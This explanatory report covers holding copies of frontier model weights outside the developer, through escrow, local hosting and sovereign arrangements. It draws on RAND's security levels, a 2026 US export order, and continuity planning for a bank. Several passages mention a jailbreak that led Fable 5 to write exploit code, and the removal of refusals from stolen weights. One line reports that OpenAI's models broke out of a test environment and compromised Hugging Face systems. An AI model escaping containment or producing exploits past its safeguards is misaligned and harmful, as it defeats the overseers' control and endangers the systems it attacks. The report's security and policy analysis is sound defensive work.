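# Placing copies of frontier AI model weights outside the developer: escrow, on-premises hosting and classified networks

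## What model weights are and what it means to hold them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most frontier models are proprietary. The developer keeps the model on machines it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. A government or company that builds its work on such a model could lose access if the developer goes out of business, decides to stop serving it or is ordered to stop. One remedy is to place a copy of the model somewhere else to give the customer continuity, the ability to keep running the model when normal access ends. The copy might be with an escrow agent, in the customer's own building, in a national data centre or on a classified network, but in each case it is another copy that could be stolen.

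### Weights and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds text through the function, and software shifts the numbers slightly after each batch until the function predicts text well. Further training shifts the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Software splits the request into tokens (fragments averaging about three quarters of a word), uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats the calculation for the token after it. Inference requires neither the training data nor the developer's involvement.

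The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they condense the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to develop. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights skips that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

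A stolen copy runs without the developer's supervision because most of that supervision happens outside the weights. Account checks, usage limits, logging and the classifiers that screen requests and answers are programs on the developer's servers, and a thief who loads the weights elsewhere has no reason to run them. Training does build some refusals into the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot recall the file. Much of this also applies to a lawful copy, to the extent that its holder controls the machine.

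The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. At two bytes per parameter the file is two terabytes, and at half a byte, which more aggressive compression allows, it is 500 gigabytes. Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, but a single server can be enough. A server with eight AI processors of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, which holds the one-terabyte model and leaves some working space. Serving thousands of users at once takes many such servers.

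RAND considered the large size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a stolen password. Size helps only where something restricts the connection. Transferring one terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours at a gigabit per second, but about 93 days at a megabit per second. Some of the experts RAND interviewed therefore thought limits on output rate were an extremely useful defence, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. These limits also don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

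Model weights are a definite object. An organisation can lock up a weight file, count its copies and destroy them, so it makes sense to ask who has custody of it. RAND's later study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers something less definite, the know-how behind AI systems, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. People can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

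### Four things that "having a copy" can mean

Having a copy of a model can mean possessing the encrypted file, possessing the key that decrypts it, operating the machines that run the model, or being entitled to use the model. Each of these may be true of a different party. Suppose a hospital group relies on a proprietary model to sort referrals. An escrow agent stores the encrypted file, the developer keeps the key, and a data-centre company operates the servers set aside for the model. The hospital group has a contract entitling it to use the model if the developer's own service fails, but neither it nor any of the other three can run the model alone.

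If the key is kept elsewhere, a burglar who steals the escrow agent's copy of the weights gets only unreadable data. The developer can stop everyone else from decrypting the weights by withholding the key, but if the developer collapses and the key is lost, the hospital has paid to store data it cannot read. The data-centre company has nothing worth stealing until the model starts running. From then on, the decrypted weights ordinarily sit in the memory of machines that its administrators control. (Confidential computing tries to change this by processing data inside hardware meant to keep it unreadable to the machine's operator.) The hospital has a legal right that a court may enforce, but it still needs the key to decrypt the weights.

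The hospital can keep working only if the file, key, machines and entitlement are all available when it needs them. A thief can ignore the entitlement and supply their own machines, so they need only the file and the key, or access to a machine where the weights are already decrypted. Dividing custody among more parties therefore makes theft harder, but it also adds parties whose failure or refusal would leave the user without a working model.

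Policy documents tend to divide the field more coarsely. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, distinguishes developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users, and wants governments to make each group secure the systems it controls. That division is sensible for assigning duties, but the label "inference provider" doesn't specify who holds the key.

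The common names for outside copies have the same weakness, since each settles some of the four elements and leaves others open:

- **Escrow** is a deposit with a third party, who releases it to a named beneficiary once agreed conditions hold, such as the supplier's insolvency.
- **On-premises** means that the model runs in the customer's own building, whoever operates the machines. RAND uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a separate organisation runs the model independently of the developer.
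- **Sovereign hosting** means running a model inside a country under arrangements meant to limit foreign control. A foreign company may still operate the machines or hold the key.
- An **air gap** is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. It shuts out remote thieves, and it also shuts out the developer's live monitoring.
- A **classified enclave** is a separate government network cleared for secret information. It can span many buildings, so people far from the server may be able to reach the model.

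### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well to guard these copies nearly always use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defined five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system at each level can probably withstand, and described a benchmark set of measures for each.

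| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, central key management, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
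| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND intended the benchmarks for calibration and warned against treating them as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Work on it has continued, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres.

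RAND noted that a less secure additional copy lets an attacker steal the weights even where security is otherwise comprehensive. If a developer at SL4 places a readable copy with a custodian at SL2, the model is protected against theft only at SL2. RAND also mostly assumed that the state attacker is foreign and works in secret. It expected defence to be significantly harder where a country's intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil. This matters for copies held outside the developer because the government of the host country may itself be a concern.

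### What developers commit to

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, the third level on its own scale. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only an industry recommendation, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons or could automate AI research. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

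This is a retreat from Anthropic's earlier position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the old policy bound the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now holds that some of those promises make sense only if competitors match them, because if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones set the pace. It still promises to match its competitors, delaying its own work if necessary, where it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models have contained the risk. The argument may well be right about pausing, but it is less persuasive about security, since a company can guard its weights better without waiting for anyone, although doing so takes money and makes work less convenient.

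ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenarios behind the standard involve many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a general method of defeating the safeguards would bring this about more readily than theft. A custodian who takes "ASL-3" to mean "SL3" will therefore overestimate the protection against insiders, and outside copies increase the number of insiders. Anthropic's policy does have one procedural clause that bears on such copies, which has a designated officer review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

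The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European rules, lists measures for protecting weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, approval by several people, detailed logging, rate-limited access, staff screening and outside audits against general standards such as ISO 27001. These measures are reasonable, and several match items in RAND's SL2 and SL3 benchmarks. But OpenAI does not place its controls on RAND's scale or name the class of attacker they should defeat. If weights were stolen, an outsider could not tell whether the controls had failed or had never been meant to stop that kind of attacker.

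OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability called High and Critical. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the policy left the response to Critical capability unspecified. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", again without a target level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*. Between the two announcements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI would revise the framework. It also described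 stricter isolation of OpenAI's research systems, which began after the company's own models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who hosts such a model has to contain it as well as protect it from theft.

Beyond these two companies, written commitments are thinner. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much higher scores were achievable. The reviewers found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions, and some commitments that had weakened between versions without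 clear justification. The scores measure what companies wrote about risk management as a whole, of which weight security is only one part, and they predate the 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies' actual security practices are harder to establish. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and added that no one states this publicly. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than twenty experts and concluded that the field had yet to adopt systematic security practices. Some of its authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, which the paper discloses. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concluded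 from case studies of other regulated industries that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches cast doubt on self-regulation.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary but that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. A prospective custodian still cannot tell from a legal duty to publish a framework which attackers the developer's own storage can withstand. For now, the custodian has to ask the developer directly and get the answer into the contract.

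## Deciding which interruption a copy has to cover

A customer who asks for a copy of a model usually has one kind of interruption in mind, but a copy that covers it may be useless in another. The six most important interruptions are a technical outage, the supplier's insolvency, the model's retirement, a refusal by the supplier, a government order and the loss of the network. How well a copy covers each one depends largely on whether it is already loaded on machines and answering requests (a running copy) or kept encrypted until someone needs it (a stored copy).

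### What a local copy does in each case

Most technical outages last minutes or hours. A stored copy is too slow to help, because the customer has to obtain the key, load the weights and test the result, and the supplier will probably have restored the service by then. A running copy can take over at once if it has enough machines for the normal load. But its weights stay decrypted the whole time, so the customer accepts a permanent risk of theft to avoid a few hours of inconvenience. Local machines also break down, and a customer with one small site might have more outages than its supplier.

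A stored copy is most useful when the developer becomes insolvent, because there may be no supplier left to wait for and the customer will often have weeks to start a replacement. To use the copy, the customer needs a key that doesn't depend on the bankrupt company, a licence that survives the bankruptcy, suitable hardware, and staff who can run the model without the developer's help. The copy will receive no more updates. The weights are among the developer's most valuable assets, and whoever buys them may keep the service going or dispute the customer's right to a separate copy.

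Developers retire old models to free machines for newer ones, and most customers move to the successor. A copy matters to a customer that has approved one exact version, such as a hospital that has tested a model on its own referrals and would have to repeat the tests on a new one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 followed in November. If a hospital had begun six months of tests when Fable 5 was released, two newer versions would have been out by the time it finished. A local copy would let the hospital keep using the version it tested, if the licence allows it, but that version's flaws would remain too.

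A supplier may also refuse to serve a customer that is still willing to pay, over a breach of its rules, a disagreement about price, or a use it objects to, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Whether a copy helps then depends on who holds the key and what the contract permits. If they foresee such a dispute, the supplier will want to keep the power to stop the model and the customer will want to remove that power, so they have to settle the matter before the copy exists.

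When a government orders the supplier to stop, a local copy with a local key will still work, but the customer may break the law by using it, and the supplier's staff may have to withdraw.

If a cable fails or a cyberattack forces an organisation to disconnect, only systems on its own side of the break will keep working. The model, its key, and any databases and search tools it relies on must therefore all be there. If the key expires unless the supplier renews it online, the model will stop working some time after the connection fails. Any local model meets this need, though, including one whose weights are already public.

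| Interruption | Would a local copy keep the service running? | What else the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Yes, if it is already running; a stored copy starts too late | Spare hardware, staff on call, automatic switching |
| Supplier insolvency | Yes, without further updates | A key outside the supplier's control, a licence that survives bankruptcy, hardware, self-sufficient staff |
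| Retirement of the model | Yes, in the exact version | Permission to keep using it, hardware, staff to maintain the surrounding software |
| Supplier's refusal | Only if the supplier cannot withhold the key | An enforceable right to continue, hardware, self-sufficient staff |
| Government order | Technically yes, with a local key; lawfully only in some cases | Legal permission, staff whom the order does not exclude, hardware |
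| Loss of the network | Yes, if every part is local | A key that needs no online renewal, local data and tools, power, staff on site |

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government caused the fifth kind of interruption for customers three days after the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, a second version of the same underlying model, on the same day as Fable 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity under Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

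The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some of the first testers of an earlier Mythos preview kept their access to it, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,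 was among those cut off.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with openly published weights. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it named the models it had tested, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The dispute made no difference to customers, who lost the service on the evening of 12 June, before anyone had argued the case in public.

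Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Those rules let the department send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Rozenshtein called this the first enforcement of export controls over access to an AI model. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology. But it had applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

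It remains doubtful whether the department had the power to do this. The regulations treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it a considerable stretch to call the exchange a release. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

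These doubts do not protect someone who holds the weights. Rozenshtein called weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review agreed that access to them is probably a release. A foreign customer who gives up remote access for a local copy is therefore choosing the arrangement over which the US government has the strongest legal power.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the large cloud platforms to follow. Most users had been without it for about 19 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often than before. It also promised the government early access to future models,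 faster reports of new bypasses, and computing power for tests. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change" but set no criteria for doing so, and customers had no notice or say at any stage.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter as ending the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, so the requirement had evidently covered all three. On a plain reading, a European hospital that held its own copy of Fable 5 that June might have stayed within the rules if it had received the copy lawfully and kept using it for the same purpose. But it would have needed a licence to receive an updated version, and probably to show the weights to an engineer from a third country. An escrow agent would probably have needed one to release a stored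 copy. A customer who wants protection against this kind of order therefore needs both the copy and the key before the order arrives.

### Europe's response

While the controls were still in force, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner and proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, as The Express Tribune reported in *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Proell gave no method and acknowledged that many people would doubt whether it was possible. He also didn't specify whether he meant a European office, a European shareholding, or a data centre with a copy of the weights. Only the data centre could have kept Fable 5 running in June.

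The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By 10 September, Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

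The June order explains only part of this delay, since Commerce had lifted it ten weeks earlier. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which international partners could have the model, so ENISA was waiting for permission to start using it. A continuity copy preserves access that a customer already has, so it cannot help a customer the supplier has not yet approved. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the agency had another strong model to work with.

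### The case for guaranteed access

Governments of middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no frontier developer, were already worried about depending on American AI before June. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the order. The paper found that the main reaction abroad was concern about a US "kill switch", with much less attention to how the model could be misused. It predicts that these countries will seek guaranteed access to foreign models and build domestic capacity in case the guarantee fails.

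The fullest argument for such guarantees, Leicht's February essay *Import Imperatives*, predates the order. Leicht argued that companies with weaker AI will lose business to rivals with better systems, and that officials without it will struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. The need is more pressing in security, because attackers can get near-frontier capability from stolen models, bypassed safeguards or open releases, and a country defending itself with something weaker is at a disadvantage. Leicht thought middle powers could not realistically build frontier models and should import them under agreements backed by their governments, because ordinary customer accounts leave the terms to young companies that keep changing their prices and products. In an interview that Reed summarised, Leicht instead proposed that a group of allied democracies build their own models,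 at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

A guarantee also needs something to make the other side keep it. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, advises countries to offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for long-term access to models or computing power. Forethought, a research organisation, goes further and proposes that middle powers stop supplying AI chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington denies them the access their security requires. Stanford's programme warned that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the other side will then find new suppliers, and reported that many people do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. The more Washington would be harmed by breaking a promise of access, the more reliable that promise probably is. The harm would not be trivial. Rozenshtein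 thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Hosting the model in Europe would not make the promise much firmer if a US company ran the site, because the company must obey US orders wherever its servers are, and it normally controls the keys and the updates. The same is true of products such as AWS AI Factories, in which Amazon operates machines inside the customer's own data centre. The June order also excluded Anthropic's foreign employees, so if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Vienna with Austrian engineers, those engineers would have lost access along with the customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has promised European governments it would go to court against an order to suspend its services there. Such a promise has some value in a long dispute, but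 it would have done little in the 90 minutes that Anthropic had.

Hosting makes more difference if a local organisation holds the weights and the key and employs the people who run the machines. A foreign government can then no longer stop the model by instructing its supplier. It has to persuade or threaten the local organisation, and the host country's government may take the other side. That gives the developer a reason to refuse such an arrangement and its government a reason to forbid it. Even a host that secured one would have only the version it received. A weight file is a stockpile of a kind, so Leicht's claim that nobody can stockpile AI capability is too strong, but the file holds only one model, without the machines to run it or the versions that follow.

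Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a more modest division: countries would pool whatever needs scale and keep national control over applications and deployment. A government that controls the software around the model can replace the model more easily, without holding a copy of anyone's weights.

### Options that add no frontier copy

Several arrangements can keep a service running without placing proprietary frontier weights anywhere new.

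A second supplier is the most obvious alternative to placing a copy. The customer keeps accounts with two developers, and each continues to run its own model where it already does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised customers in June to search their systems for every tool that called the suspended models, including calls made under an alias or through an automatic fallback. Before sending work to another model, customers then had to check that it met their data rules and their promises to clients. Spencer Fane recommended preparing for a switch with a written migration plan, rehearsals, a fixed recovery time, and a contractual right to use a competitor's model in an emergency.

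Buying the same model through a second channel protects a customer from a fault in one channel, but not from an order that applies to the model itself. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The June order applied to the model, and access through the cloud providers returned later than access through Anthropic.

Two American suppliers are also both subject to US government orders. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, and it had to wait until 8 July for approval of a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) treats the two episodes as parts of one undeclared licensing regime. Their effects differed, because OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had and only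 waited for a new one. Still, anyone whose main worry is a US order should look for at least one fallback outside US control.

Reserved capacity is machine time that a supplier sets aside for one customer under contract, so that demand from others does not slow that customer's service during a shortage. Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer: higher prices, throttled supply and a complete cut-off. Reserved capacity addresses throttling, and a well-drafted contract can also fix the price, but neither protects against a cut-off, because the supplier still owns the machines. Leicht also warns that a supplier can always cite a technical constraint that the contract did not foresee, and recommends spreading purchases across several providers and countries.

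An open-weight fallback is a model whose developer has published the weights. The customer can run it on its own machines or rent machines from any of several hosts, and there is no key for a supplier to withhold. Another copy does not add to the risk of theft, since anyone can download the weights. Published weights also fit the exception in US export rules for widely available software much better than a secret model does. The customer still has to provide hardware, staff and its own safeguards. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which some governments and companies will not accept.

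The drawback of this option is lower capability. In February Leicht put open models "usually a generation behind" the frontier. Estimates usually put the lag in months, although RUSI notes that people dispute the data behind them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a six-month lag would equal about two such releases. The gap varies by task, however. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, while Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. RUSI likewise found that some open models had nearly caught up on cybersecurity benchmarks but still trailed in the most difficult reasoning about exploits. A customer learns more by running the open model on a few hundred of its own tasks than from any general ranking.

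An older or smaller model from the same supplier would have been enough for many customers in June. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, and Anthropic now passes it the requests that Fable 5's filters block. This fallback is cheap and familiar, but it stops working if the supplier does. A customer who also wants protection against insolvency could ask for a local copy of the older model. Someone could still steal this proprietary copy, but they would gain less from it than from the newest weights, and the developer may be more willing to agree.

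### A bank that must survive 90 days

The board of an imaginary European bank wants it to survive 90 days without its main supplier, an American frontier developer. Financial regulators already expect banks to plan their exit from critical suppliers. Ninety days is nearly five times as long as the June suspension. The bank sends its supplier 500 million tokens a day and receives 50 million in reply. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that costs $6,000 a day.

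Fraud alerts, payment queries and complaints make up 60% of the bank's work and cannot wait. The other 40%, rewriting old software and preparing research, can stop for three months with some loss. Moving the essential work to a second supplier with similar prices would cost $3,600 a day, or $324,000 over the three months. The bank sends that supplier 5% of its requests all year to keep the connection working. This adds almost nothing to the bill, because the bank would otherwise pay its main supplier for those requests.

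The second supplier covers an outage, an insolvency, a retirement and a refusal. It may not cover a US order if it is also American, and it does not cover a loss of the network. To cover those two cases, the bank installs an open-weight model in its own data centre. The essential work produces 30 million output tokens a day, or about 350 a second on average, and perhaps three times that at the busiest hour. If the bank's tests show that one server can sustain 600 tokens a second on this work, it needs two servers and a spare. It has to buy them beforehand because many other customers would want the same machines in a general cut-off.

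Suppose the tests also show that the open-weight model handles most fraud alerts as well as the frontier model does, but leaves an extra 2,000 a day for a person to check. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Over 90 days the bank would need 1,890 extra person-days of work. If it expects to lose both suppliers for that long once in twenty years, that averages about 95 person-days a year.

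That figure is the most a local copy of the frontier model could save the bank on its essential work, before it pays for hardware, a licence and guards. The copy is plainly not worth having for fraud alerts. The saving is also uncertain, because the same US order that made the bank need the copy might stop the supplier from renewing its key.

The answer would be different for a task that extra staff cannot do. If the bank relied on a model like Mythos 5 to find flaws in its payment systems before criminals did, and its tests showed that the open-weight model missed the serious ones, losing the frontier model for 90 days could leave the bank exposed for that long to attackers who still had something comparable. The bank should first ask whether a second supplier outside US control can do that job. If none can, it has a reason to ask for a copy, which needs to serve only the few people who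 do that work.

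## Depositing weights with an escrow agent

A customer that wants model weights only if its supplier goes bankrupt can ask the supplier to deposit an encrypted copy with an escrow agent. Software buyers have used such deposits for decades, usually for source code, the human-readable text engineers use to build and repair a program. The contracts would need only moderate changes to cover model weights. Using the weights would be harder, because most customers lack the equipment and skills to run a frontier model.

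### How software escrow works

The supplier makes the deposit, the agent stores it, and the customer (the beneficiary) may receive it if a release condition occurs. Traverse Legal's *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity* describes a single contract between all three parties. UpCounsel notes that some arrangements use separate contracts, which must then make each party's obligations clear. The escrow agreement governs only the deposit, and the customer's right to use the software comes from a licence or service contract.

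Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* gives the supplier 20 business days to upload a complete deposit and requires another copy after each new release. The agent then runs any verification tests the parties have agreed on. Without such an agreement, the agent may not check the deposit at all, since agents do not normally evaluate deposits without instructions. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, the North American version, also includes a schedule of the supplier's cloud accounts and servers for software that runs in a public cloud.

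Common release conditions are insolvency, the end of the service, a failure to provide support and a serious breach of contract. Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, recommends adding conditions specific to AI, such as the supplier choosing to retire or replace a model. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept that condition, because developers retire models routinely and the agent would eventually have to release every deposit.

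When a release condition occurs, the customer notifies the agent and asks for the deposit. The agent informs the supplier and gives it a fixed period to object. If the supplier objects, the deposit ordinarily stays with the agent until the parties settle or an arbitrator or court decides. A condition that an outsider can check, such as ten consecutive days without service, leaves less room for delay than "material breach". VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, warns public bodies that suppliers will probably resist escrow and advises them to insist on clearly defined conditions. Even an undisputed release only delivers the files. The customer must then read, rebuild and redeploy the application itself, as the escrow company Escode explains.

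### Exit plans and bankruptcy law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial firms a reason to consider escrow. It requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must document and test their exit plans and work out how to move the service to another provider or in-house. They must also consider which insolvency law would apply if the provider went bankrupt, and the contract must include a transition period during which the provider keeps serving them.

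None of these provisions mentions escrow, and the imaginary European bank could probably satisfy them with its second supplier and its open-weight model. But a transition period is only useful if the supplier still has staff and machines and is legally allowed to serve the customer. A bankrupt supplier may have neither staff nor machines, and depositing the weights in escrow is one way to prepare for that.

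In *SS2/21*, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit", for example after a provider's insolvency, and to consider temporary measures such as "contractual or escrow arrangements". It lets firms choose the form of exit, so they have a reason to raise escrow with their suppliers but no duty to obtain it. Buying an off-the-shelf machine-learning model may not count as outsourcing, but the regulator still expects controls as robust as those for an equally important outsourcing arrangement.

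*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets a US government procurement demand for "irrevocable government use rights" as, in effect, a demand for weights that no vendor can withdraw. That reading goes further than the phrase, since a government can have an irrevocable right to use a model without possessing the weights. An escrow deposit would be one way to back the right without handing over the weights at the start.

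The main legal support for escrow in the United States is section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1988. When a company goes bankrupt, the trustee who manages its affairs may reject contracts that neither side has finished carrying out. Under GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, if the trustee rejects a licence to intellectual property, the customer can treat the licence as ended or keep its rights. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties and give up certain claims against the bankrupt company. The trustee must hand over the licensed property if the contract provides for it, and must not stop the customer from getting it from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

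This protection extends to agreements "supplementary" to the licence. Goldman's *Drafting Exercises* offers a sample clause in which the supplier acknowledges that the escrow agreement is supplementary. Model weights probably qualify as the licensed property. The 1988 law on GovInfo covers trade secrets and works of authorship. Weights that a company keeps secret fit well as trade secrets, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers set by software. The law firm Skadden (2010) adds that the right covers physical "embodiments" of the property, which the Senate report took to include electronic media, so a drive containing weights should count.

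Most customers of frontier developers have bought a service and hold no licence to the weights. Section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy case began, so it gives these customers no claim to the weights. To benefit, a customer needs a licence to run the weights that takes effect when it signs the contract, even if it may use that licence only after the escrow agent releases the weights.

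Section 365(n) also doesn't require the bankrupt company to host, repair or improve the model. The customer gets no rights in anything the company creates after filing, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. A trustee might challenge a release condition that consists of bankruptcy alone, because another part of section 365 generally overrides clauses that change a contract solely because one party has gone bankrupt. Another of Goldman's samples requires the licensor to deliver the material on bankruptcy unless it chooses to keep performing. If it does keep performing, it must deliver the material when it rejects the contract. A customer whose service continues during the case has no urgent need for the copy.

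### What the deposit has to contain

Restoring the customer's service takes more than the weight file, so the agent needs to hold several other things.

| Part of the deposit | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code, with the exact version of every library | Spreads the model across processors and handles many requests at once | Engineers must write a replacement, which may be slow or faulty |
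| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered fragments used in training, and back | The model produces nonsense |
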